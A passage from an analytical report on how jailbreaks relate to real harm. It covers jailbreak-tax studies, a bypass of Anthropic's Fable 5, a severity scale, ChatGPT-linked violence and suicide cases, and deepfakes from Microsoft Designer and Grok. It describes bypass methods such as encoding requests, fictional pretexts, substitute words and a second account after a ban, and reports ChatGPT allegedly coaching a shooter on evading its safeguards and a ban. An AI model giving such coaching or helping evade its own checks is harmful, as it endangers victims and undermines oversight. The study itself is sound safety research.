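Until recently, jailbreaks also seemed to make a model's answers worse, which was another reason to think that a bypass added little. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) reported that researchers often claimed success rates near 100% using methods that overstated how harmful the answers were. A model might stop refusing but give a vague or wrong answer. The paper also found that jailbreaks that bypassed a model's trained refusals tended to make it less capable.

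It is hard to measure this directly, since few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good and nobody should test them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a neat way round the problem. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke the models and marked the results. In one version they reworded sums so that they seemed to be about bombs. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

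tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

A model that normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 50%. The figure is based only on questions the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, even though they were about equally good at stopping refusals. The highest taxes came from methods that reworded the question heavily, probably because some of its meaning was lost.

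Those models were from 2024, and the loss of performance from jailbreaking has since fallen sharply. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, using difficult science questions in place of harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, it did better on every set of questions than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

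The researchers traced much of the difference to disguised questions. Many jailbreaks hide a request in some kind of code, which a weak model may fail to decode. A strong model decodes the question and answers it normally. The most effective jailbreak in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, and it got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the company's filters, depending on the model.

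Jailbreaks still reduce performance on difficult work. The loss was greater on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact, and in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out by itself, jailbreaks lowered performance by an average of 40%. The main figures may also overstate how well an attacker would do. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, which someone who doesn't know the right answer cannot do. Still, the researchers all work for Anthropic, and the finding that jailbreaks leave its best models almost intact does not help the company. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making answers worse when arguing that a product is safe, and there is no obvious reason to ignore that advice with newer models.

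These results raise the estimate of u, the share of bypasses that yield something usable, in the chain from attempt to harm. They don't show whether the same material was available elsewhere, which became the main issue when the US government learned of a bypass of Fable 5.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong guardrails and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

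On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government applied export controls to both models. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

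It came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin, and the new filter widened that margin. As a result, programmers have more harmless requests blocked during ordinary work, whether or not the gap it closed was dangerous.

Anthropic maintains that Amazon's method exposed some routine defensive work that the filter blocked only out of caution, and none of the unusual hacking ability that Mythos 5 offers. Its staff gave the same task to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried, even Haiku 4.5, could produce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end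 of June in the same minor category, and said that nobody had yet found a universal one.

Its account includes very little about the government's reasons beyond the fact that the order followed Amazon's report. Officials may have been thinking more cautiously. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind a set of guardrails, and three days after launch somebody had found a way past at least one of them. Officials could not have known that afternoon whether the next attempt would reach something worse. But the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already selected, so they may have been concerned about more than Amazon's bypass.

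Anthropic was judging its own product at a time when it badly wanted that product back on sale. Comparing Fable 5 with other models was the right way to measure what the bypass added, but Anthropic doesn't describe how much direction its staff gave the other models, and a flaw is easier to find when someone already knows roughly where it is. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and a method that unlocked easy ones might have unlocked harder ones too. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and that government testers agreed that the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. That makes its conclusion more credible, although Anthropic is also the source for the testers' opinion.

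### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Companies and officials had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, which was part of the difficulty in June. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale runs from 0 to 4 (none, low, medium, high and critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

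| Axis | What it measures | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
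| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

An assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise it but not lower it. A narrow jailbreak could move up, for instance, if it had revealed a critical flaw in software that everybody uses. If the score for capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and gives the jailbreak level 0, however broad, easy and well known it may be.

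Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into many systems that nobody knew how to defend. Capability gain would have been high and the jailbreak serious. The same output from a jailbroken model today would be rated as zero capability gain and a level 0 jailbreak, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

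This is the same idea of uplift that the trials use, and it prevents alarm over jailbreaks that reveal only what is already in a manual. It also happens to suit Anthropic, which drafted the scale soon after Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's guardrails. That bypass would presumably score 0 if every other model could match what Fable 5 did for the researchers.

A more general problem is that the comparison includes other AI models. If five companies release equally capable models with equally weak guardrails, a jailbreak of any one adds nothing, because an attacker could use the other four. Each company can then truthfully report a level of 0, even though the attacker may have gained a great deal compared with a world without such models. The scale can help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is less suited to judging how much danger the industry as a whole has created.

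Anthropic's scale also does not measure harm that has occurred. A jailbreak can reach level 4 on the day a researcher reports it, before anybody has used it against a real target, and Amazon's findings were only grade 1 evidence. A bypass can also contribute to actual harm without ever getting a score. Fraud that involves no malware falls outside the filters that Anthropic built the scale around, so the fraudster's fake bank letter would not be scored, even if his victim paid.

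## Police and court records of violence, poisoning, overdose and suicide

Testers and trial volunteers don't mean to hurt anyone, so their results go no further than a transcript or a plan. In police and court records, someone is already dead or injured, and investigators or lawyers work backwards to the chats.

How much a police or court record proves depends on who wrote it. When police describe chats found on a seized laptop, they have usually established that the chats took place, but not that the chats affected what happened. A complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit, may quote the same kind of log, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose the quotations, which have not yet been tested at trial. The defendant's reply is just as selective. Six cases, all involving ChatGPT, show how much the evidence varies.

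### Questions that needed no disguise

On New Year's Day 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old Army Green Beret, had shot himself just before the blast. Seven people had minor injuries, and the hotel was almost undamaged. Six days later, police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. According to Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), he had asked about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. Reuters' *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025) adds that he tried to work out how much explosive he needed.

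Neither report mentions a refusal or any attempt to get around one. Many people ask whether fireworks are legal in a particular state. A chatbot should be more careful with a question about quantities of explosive, but the police described his questions but not ChatGPT's answers. He was a soldier who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, and he may well have known more about explosives than most people who ask a chatbot about them. Because he is dead, no criminal trial will examine whether the answers helped.

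In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU). The technology site Futurism reports that Phoenix Ikner, the 20-year-old accused of the killings, had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting, how to operate part of his gun and what ammunition to use. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor has since sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. Neither report describes a pretext or any other method of bypassing ChatGPT's guardrails.

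Most of those questions are mundane on their own, since a gun's manual explains how it works and a shop assistant will recommend ammunition, but they look like a warning alongside a question about the public reaction to a shooting. Whether this was a guardrail failure therefore depends partly on whether guardrails should judge single messages or a user's whole history. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument is much stronger if the questions were spread among months of homework queries than if they came in a single evening.

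The evidence on the South Korean poisonings is limited. OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* is a short, AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, and the OECD says such entries do not represent its official views. According to the entry, a woman poisoned two men after asking ChatGPT about drug interactions, and two people died. The entry calls the chatbot's role "pivotal" but does not describe ChatGPT's answers or say whether the woman could have found the same information through a pharmacist or a leaflet.

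A poisoner doesn't need to disguise a question about drug interactions, because patients and carers ask about them all the time, usually to avoid an accident. A chatbot that refused to answer would put some of those people at risk. This is the only one of the six cases in which someone allegedly used a chemical substance against other people, and she reportedly asked about drugs, not a chemical weapon.

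The OECD entry also covers a student in California who died of an overdose after getting drug advice from ChatGPT. The *ChatGPT users* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, describes a teenager who "repeatedly" sought guidance on drug use. This could mean that the student asked a series of new questions, each of which ChatGPT answered, or kept rewording a question that ChatGPT had refused, which would be a jailbreak.

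The right guardrail response is less clear for this student than for a would-be gunman. Some health services give drug users safety advice, on the grounds that people who will take drugs anyway are safer with accurate information. A chatbot that refuses all their questions leaves them to guess, but answering every question may appear to condone drug use, and the chatbot may get the dose wrong.

### Tumbler Ridge and the second account

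On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

Mother Jones (2026) reports that in June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's automated review flagged the shooter for describing scenarios of gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account instead. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, she opened another account and kept using ChatGPT.

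Her second account is the best-established bypass in the six cases because the company acknowledges it. As far as anyone has reported, it took no particular skill.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter may also have jailbroken ChatGPT. In September 2026, Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. A version of the investigation published in November, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), quotes the chatbot as writing "Just be clever about it." MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that ChatGPT reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban.

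If that is accurate, the case is both a guardrail failure and a jailbreak. The guardrail failed when ChatGPT explained which pretext would work, and she jailbroke it by using that pretext. One plausible cause is that chatbots often soften a refusal by offering acceptable help, such as with a story. The offer is useful to novelists, but it also shows other users what they could falsely claim to get an answer.

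The sourcing for this part is weaker than for the ban. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the September article did not describe its sources, and the November follow-up relied on several unnamed ones. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that Follman was still trying to get answers from OpenAI in late September. The evidence improved on 8 December, when a court released filings that quote the chats. Several reporters have described them, including McQue (2026) in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*.

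Much of what the filings quote was said without disguise. *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2025 a user told ChatGPT she had thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. ChatGPT allegedly replied that dark thoughts without intention to act were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. In other exchanges, she said she had access to guns and raised the idea of attacking a shopping mall, and ChatGPT allegedly told her that it was taking her seriously but would not contact the police. If the quotations are fair, these are plain guardrail failures.

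Some of the exchanges must have come after the ban, because Johnson describes a conversation from around August 2025, six months before the shooting, in which the shooter asked how people would see her after an attack. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that the families also accuse ChatGPT of helping her 3D-print a weapon part.

OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected most of its arguments and ordered the release, but let the parties withhold conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons. That precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot yet judge the passages most relevant to uplift, including whether the advice was any good.

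It is unclear what a successful ban would have changed. She could have moved to another company's chatbot, and she had allegedly told ChatGPT about her access to guns. However, uplift trials measure how well people perform a task, and these complaints are as much about motivation as about ability. A search engine can supply facts about guns, but it does not reply warmly for months to someone who is talking herself into using them. Whether the replies strengthened her intention cannot be established from a chat log.

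Reporting the account to the police might have done more than a better ban. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's global affairs team of overruling recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not report the account.

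### Adam Raine

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from his chat history.

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents say Adam began by using ChatGPT for homework and gradually came to confide in it. They allege that it was discussing suicide methods with him by January 2025 and helping him plan by April. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The AI Incident Database's summary includes a further allegation that the chatbot at times discouraged him from telling his family.

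In its answer to the court, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

These counts can all be correct, but they are easy to misread. A reply that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions probably include many of the warnings. The 100 warnings average one every two or three days over the roughly nine months that Adam used ChatGPT. They show that a guardrail activated, but not that it worked, because a reply can open with a helpline number and then answer the question anyway. Only the full conversations would show how often that happened.

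OpenAI's other defence is to blame Adam's misuse and his circumvention of safety measures instead of the chatbot, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. Storyboard18, an Indian news site that relays reporting by TechCrunch, reports that the parents' lawsuit also describes him as circumventing the safeguards. If so, the two sides largely agree that he bypassed them and disagree about who was to blame for it.

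Whether "misuse" is a fair description depends largely on who first suggested the workaround. If Adam made up a false purpose by himself, he used deception to get past the safeguards, although he was a child in crisis. The word fits poorly if ChatGPT first told him which purposes it would accept, as it reportedly told the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The complete, timestamped log would show which came first.

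OpenAI's defence is awkward for the company because, to the extent that it succeeds, it makes this a case of a bypass preceding a death, which sceptics of jailbreak risk say is hard to find. If the defence fails, ChatGPT gave a 16-year-old dangerous help without his having to bypass its safeguards.

### Who answers for a bypass

Lawyers are arguing over whether a user who evades a guardrail is responsible for what follows. OpenAI relies partly on its terms of use, which bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. PC Gamer, citing the Guardian, quotes the company as attributing the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

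The parents focus on the product instead. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* makes seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict liability for a defective design, which can apply even if the maker took reasonable care. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, explains the parents' argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

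"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing word in OpenAI's list, because a company that forbids users to bypass its safety measures has plainly foreseen that some will try. The AI Incident Database dates its entry on people easily getting past ChatGPT's filters to 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released. OpenAI therefore had more than two years to learn about the problem before Adam died.

The company has a stronger argument when it says the user shares the blame, and its claim that his misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part" leaves room for a court to divide responsibility. A company has a better defence when a user deliberately bypasses its safeguards than when they fail in normal use, but the defence also depends on how difficult the bypass was. If a single false sentence was enough, and kept working for months, the safeguards were weak. The hours that skilled testers need to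 find a bypass would therefore be useful evidence in court, although they measure a determined expert's effort rather than a distressed teenager's.

Terms of use are little help to OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge and FSU cases, because the victims had no contract with the company that covered someone else's chats. The argument in those cases is mainly about what OpenAI knew and whom it should have told. OpenAI says it could not have known about the FSU gunman's plans. In the Tumbler Ridge case, its staff had discussed the shooter's account and banned it, so the company has to defend its judgement that the threat was not imminent.

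Daily Journal reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg drew a similar distinction in a murder-suicide case. He let the federal suit proceed alongside a related state case, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and those may differ between self-harm and harm to others. In the FSU litigation, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

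Most rulings so far settle where and how the cases will proceed. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped 13 lawsuits, including the Raines', so they can share evidence and legal arguments. Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reports that in September 2026 another judge returned Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI to state court. These two decisions and Corley's on the Tumbler Ridge logs do not determine whether OpenAI is liable for anyone's death.

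### Whether the harms needed a bypass

The table sorts the six cases by type of event. "None" in the grade column means that no bypass was reported. It does not indicate how serious the harm was.

| Case | People harmed | Type | Grade | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion | Seven with minor injuries; the driver shot himself | Unclear, no bypass reported | None | Police statements |
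| FSU shooting | Two killed | Guardrail failure, alleged | None | News reports and lawsuits |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Eight killed, and the shooter | Bypass through a second account, acknowledged; jailbreak and guardrail failure, alleged | 3 | OpenAI's statement, court filings, unnamed sources |
| South Korean poisonings | Two deaths reported | Probably a missing guardrail | None | One AI-generated summary |
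| California overdose | The user died | Unclear | None | Two short database entries |
| Adam Raine | The user died | Jailbreak according to OpenAI; guardrail failure according to his parents | 3 if he got round the safeguards, otherwise none | Opposing court filings |

Tumbler Ridge is grade 3 because there are victims, an acknowledged bypass, and chat logs from after the ban that include discussion of an attack. No case reaches grade 4, which requires good reason to think the person's other options would have failed. The guns did not come from a chatbot, and much of the information was probably available elsewhere.

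Four of the six cases involve no reported bypass. Even in Tumbler Ridge, the shooter allegedly described her violent thoughts openly and got sympathetic replies before OpenAI banned her. This is consistent with most of the harm on record needing no bypass, but six cases are too few to establish that. The accounts of the poisonings and the overdose are so brief that they could easily have left out a bypass. If both cases did involve one, and OpenAI is right about Adam Raine, four of the six would involve a bypass.

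In the files, some people who went on to kill had asked a chatbot questions in plain language, so making it harder to jailbreak would not have stopped them from getting answers. Even when ChatGPT does resist, a jailbreak doesn't need to be elaborate. Mother Jones (2026) describes a reporter who simulated planning a mass shooting that April and, after some initial resistance, obtained extensive advice in about 20 minutes.

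A company could try to catch people like the FSU gunman by looking for worrying combinations of questions across a user's whole history, but many innocent people would match. If one in 100,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users asked a similar set of questions in a given week, that would be 12,000 people, nearly all of them hunters, crime writers or students of public policy. Human reviewers could look at 12,000 histories, but they would have very little information for deciding which ones to report. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff had much more information about the Tumbler Ridge shooter and debated whether to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

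### How a death becomes a case

A chat log with timestamps can show the order of events. A chatbot's answer about a type of ammunition probably influenced the purchase if the user bought it an hour later, but probably did not if the user already had it.

Case files can't show how often harm involves a chatbot, because they include only the harms that somebody connected to one. After an attack, police seize and read the attacker's phone. After an overdose or a suicide, there may be no criminal investigation, and then the chats become public only if a relative unlocks the phone, reads them, and decides to sue or talk to a reporter.

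Suppose that chatbots played some part in ten attacks and in 100 private deaths. Police find the chats in nine of the attacks, and families publicise five of the deaths. The public record then holds nine attacks and five private deaths. Attacks make up nearly two-thirds of that record, although they were one in eleven of all cases.

Lawyers also affect which cases reach court. A family is more likely to find a lawyer if the chatbot's replies look indefensible, and a user who lied to the chatbot makes a less sympathetic plaintiff. Lawsuits may therefore overrepresent guardrail failures relative to jailbreaks, which is another reason for caution about the four cases without a reported bypass. But a lawsuit also makes a jailbreak more likely to be found, because it gives the company a strong reason to search the chat log for signs of circumvention. Police have less reason to look, since it hardly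 matters to a murder charge whether the suspect told a chatbot that he was writing a novel.

Where and when cases appear also depends on the courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. That reflects when lawyers were ready to file, not a sudden rise in harm. A single event can also produce dozens of suits. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports 30 suits over Tumbler Ridge, in addition to seven from victims' families. The AI Incident Database lists a wrongful-death suit filed in California by the parents of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Many bereaved parents outside the United States would not know that they could sue there, or would lack the means to.

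All six cases involve ChatGPT, but this does not show that it is more dangerous than its competitors. It has so many users that it would appear in many criminal investigations even if it never influenced anyone. If three in ten adults in a country used it every week, and killers were no different from other adults, about three in ten killers would use it every week too. Questions to ChatGPT about the crime are better evidence of its influence than use of the app alone, but people planned attacks with search engines and library books long before chatbots existed.

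Police and court files are also likely to miss some of the most careful offenders. The AI Incident Database includes an allegation, which emerged through India's National Investigation Agency, that a suspect in the fatal Red Fort bombing in Delhi in November 2025 got bomb-making guidance from ChatGPT. Investigators can ask OpenAI for records of ChatGPT conversations, but someone who runs an open-weight model on his own laptop and then destroys the laptop leaves no company records to request.

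## Sexual images and abusive chatbot characters

A fake sexual image of a real person can itself be abuse of that person, without the user having to buy materials or travel anywhere. In the police and court files, by contrast, somebody had to act on a chatbot's answer before it could hurt anyone else.

This leaves fewer steps between attempt and harm. An attack plan may contain errors that only an expert would notice, but anyone can see whether a fake picture resembles its target, and posting it takes seconds. There is therefore probably a high chance that a bypass yields something usable, that the person acts on it and that the act hurts someone, so the bypass rate is a much better guide to harm here than it is for bombs. A picture may not distress anyone if its maker never shares it, but the harm is well documented once others see it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh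 and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 people on the effects of sexual images made or shared without consent, which included isolation and damaged relationships.

### Evading Microsoft's filters

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew about 47 million views before X suspended the account. The technology site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members shared ways of wording requests to get past the filters in Microsoft's Designer image tool. Microsoft said it could not confirm that Designer made the images, but it strengthened the filters. If 404 Media was right, this was a jailbreak with an identifiable victim, which makes it grade 3 on the four-grade scale.

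Later that year, Microsoft went to court over a more organised operation. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139. Its members allegedly used customers' login details that had been exposed online to get into AI services, altered what those services would do, and sold access with instructions for making forbidden content. The buyers often wanted sexual images of celebrities. The AI services included the image generator DALL-E, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

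Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and two months later named four of them, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. The group bypassed guardrails, but this was more than a jailbreak because it also used other people's accounts. Its customers, like people who use a shared jailbreak, did not have to work out the bypass themselves.

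Microsoft withheld the images and the celebrities' names to protect them, and it didn't say how many images or celebrities there were. Someone emailed its lawyers about a server with more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspected that some of the people writing in were members trying to blame each other. The case is good evidence that a market for bypasses existed, but it provides little evidence of how large that market was.

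### How many images Grok made

Fontana and colleagues point out that making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photo of the target, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. Grok, which is built into X, combined these steps. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok's answer was a public post.

Grok gained image editing in December 2025, and demand surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They link this fourteenfold rise to Musk's posts, not to weaker guardrails. A weakness can exist for weeks and do far more damage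 once people hear about it.

Conger and colleagues estimated how many images were sexual by running two AI models on 525,000 of them and checking a selection by hand. The campaign group CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these were sexualised, a proportion CCDH then applied to a total of 4.6 million images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, examines about 20,000 images from the eight days up to 1 January, a period that includes the start of the surge.

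Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, after X had added restrictions. They used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times and collected about 50,000 usable conversations in which Grok had made an image. An AI model and human annotators then looked for sexual images of real people made without consent.

| Estimate | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
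| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear | 65%, or 3 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Non-consensual sexual images of real people | About 3% of conversations with an image |

CCDH's 65% figure comes from a random sample of 20,000, so its sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. CCDH's estimate that Grok made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging a person's age from a picture adds uncertainty. Bouchaud's finding that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger isn't comparable with this estimate, because it includes 18-year-olds and the pictures were not necessarily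 sexual.

The definitions matter more than the sampling. CCDH's definition includes images of people in underwear or swimwear whether or not they agreed, so an image would count even if a woman had asked Grok to put her in a different bikini. The totals also count images rather than victims, and one woman may appear in dozens of them. Still, the January estimates agree fairly well. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports researcher Genevieve Oh's separate count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with averages of about 200,000 from Conger and colleagues and 270,000 from CCDH.

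Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition, which required an explicit request and a real person, so the difference between 65% and 3% does not measure the effect of restrictions. Their AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, but their final estimate, which drew on human annotation, was about 1,500. Counts that depend mainly on AI classification may therefore be too high. On the other hand, the researchers could not retrieve images for another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them, and deleted images may well have been worse than average.

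Fontana and colleagues also found that about 81% of the targets presented as feminine and nearly a quarter were private individuals. Most of the abusive conversations targeted one person.

### Whether Grok's guardrail was missing or bypassed

Most of the January images apparently required no trick. Users asked Grok in plain words to undress someone or put her in a bikini, and it did. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) attributes the images to a lack of guardrails. That lack was partly deliberate, as xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content the previous August, according to TechSpot.

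In June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) similarly found that Grok's image tool had launched without proper safeguards, and that X and Grok's maker, xAI, had broken federal privacy law. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI accepted only some of the commissioner's recommendations. The European Commission and the British media regulator, Ofcom, each opened an investigation early in the year, and Ofcom (2026) published an update in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Ofcom acted after widespread reports of sexualised deepfakes of adults and minors.

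The bikini pictures are best described as a case of a missing guardrail, because X did not announce a ban on them until mid-January. X said it continued to have "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. If Grok was always supposed to refuse requests for such nudity, the nude images were guardrail failures. Users did not have to get around a refusal to get either kind of image.

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. The drop is some evidence that many users won't look for another way to make such images when access is restricted. The following week, X said it would no longer let people prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing.

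The new rule gave users a restriction to bypass. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents that identified substitute terms people used to get past Grok's safeguards. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Asking for a leotard might be a jailbreak if the user chose the word because Grok had refused a bikini, but it might also be an ordinary request that the rule didn't cover.

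The January restrictions on X did not extend to Grok's own app and website, so many users could avoid them without a jailbreak. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the app reportedly continued to undress real people in images, which a count of jailbreaks on X would have missed.

### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to view child sexual abuse imagery so that it can get it removed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The increase has continued, and bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports 6,310 illegal images in six months, nearly three times the monthly rate in 2025, when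 the total for the year was roughly 4,500.

These figures count only what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* adds that creators sometimes make large sets of images showing the same child, so the number of images isn't the number of children.

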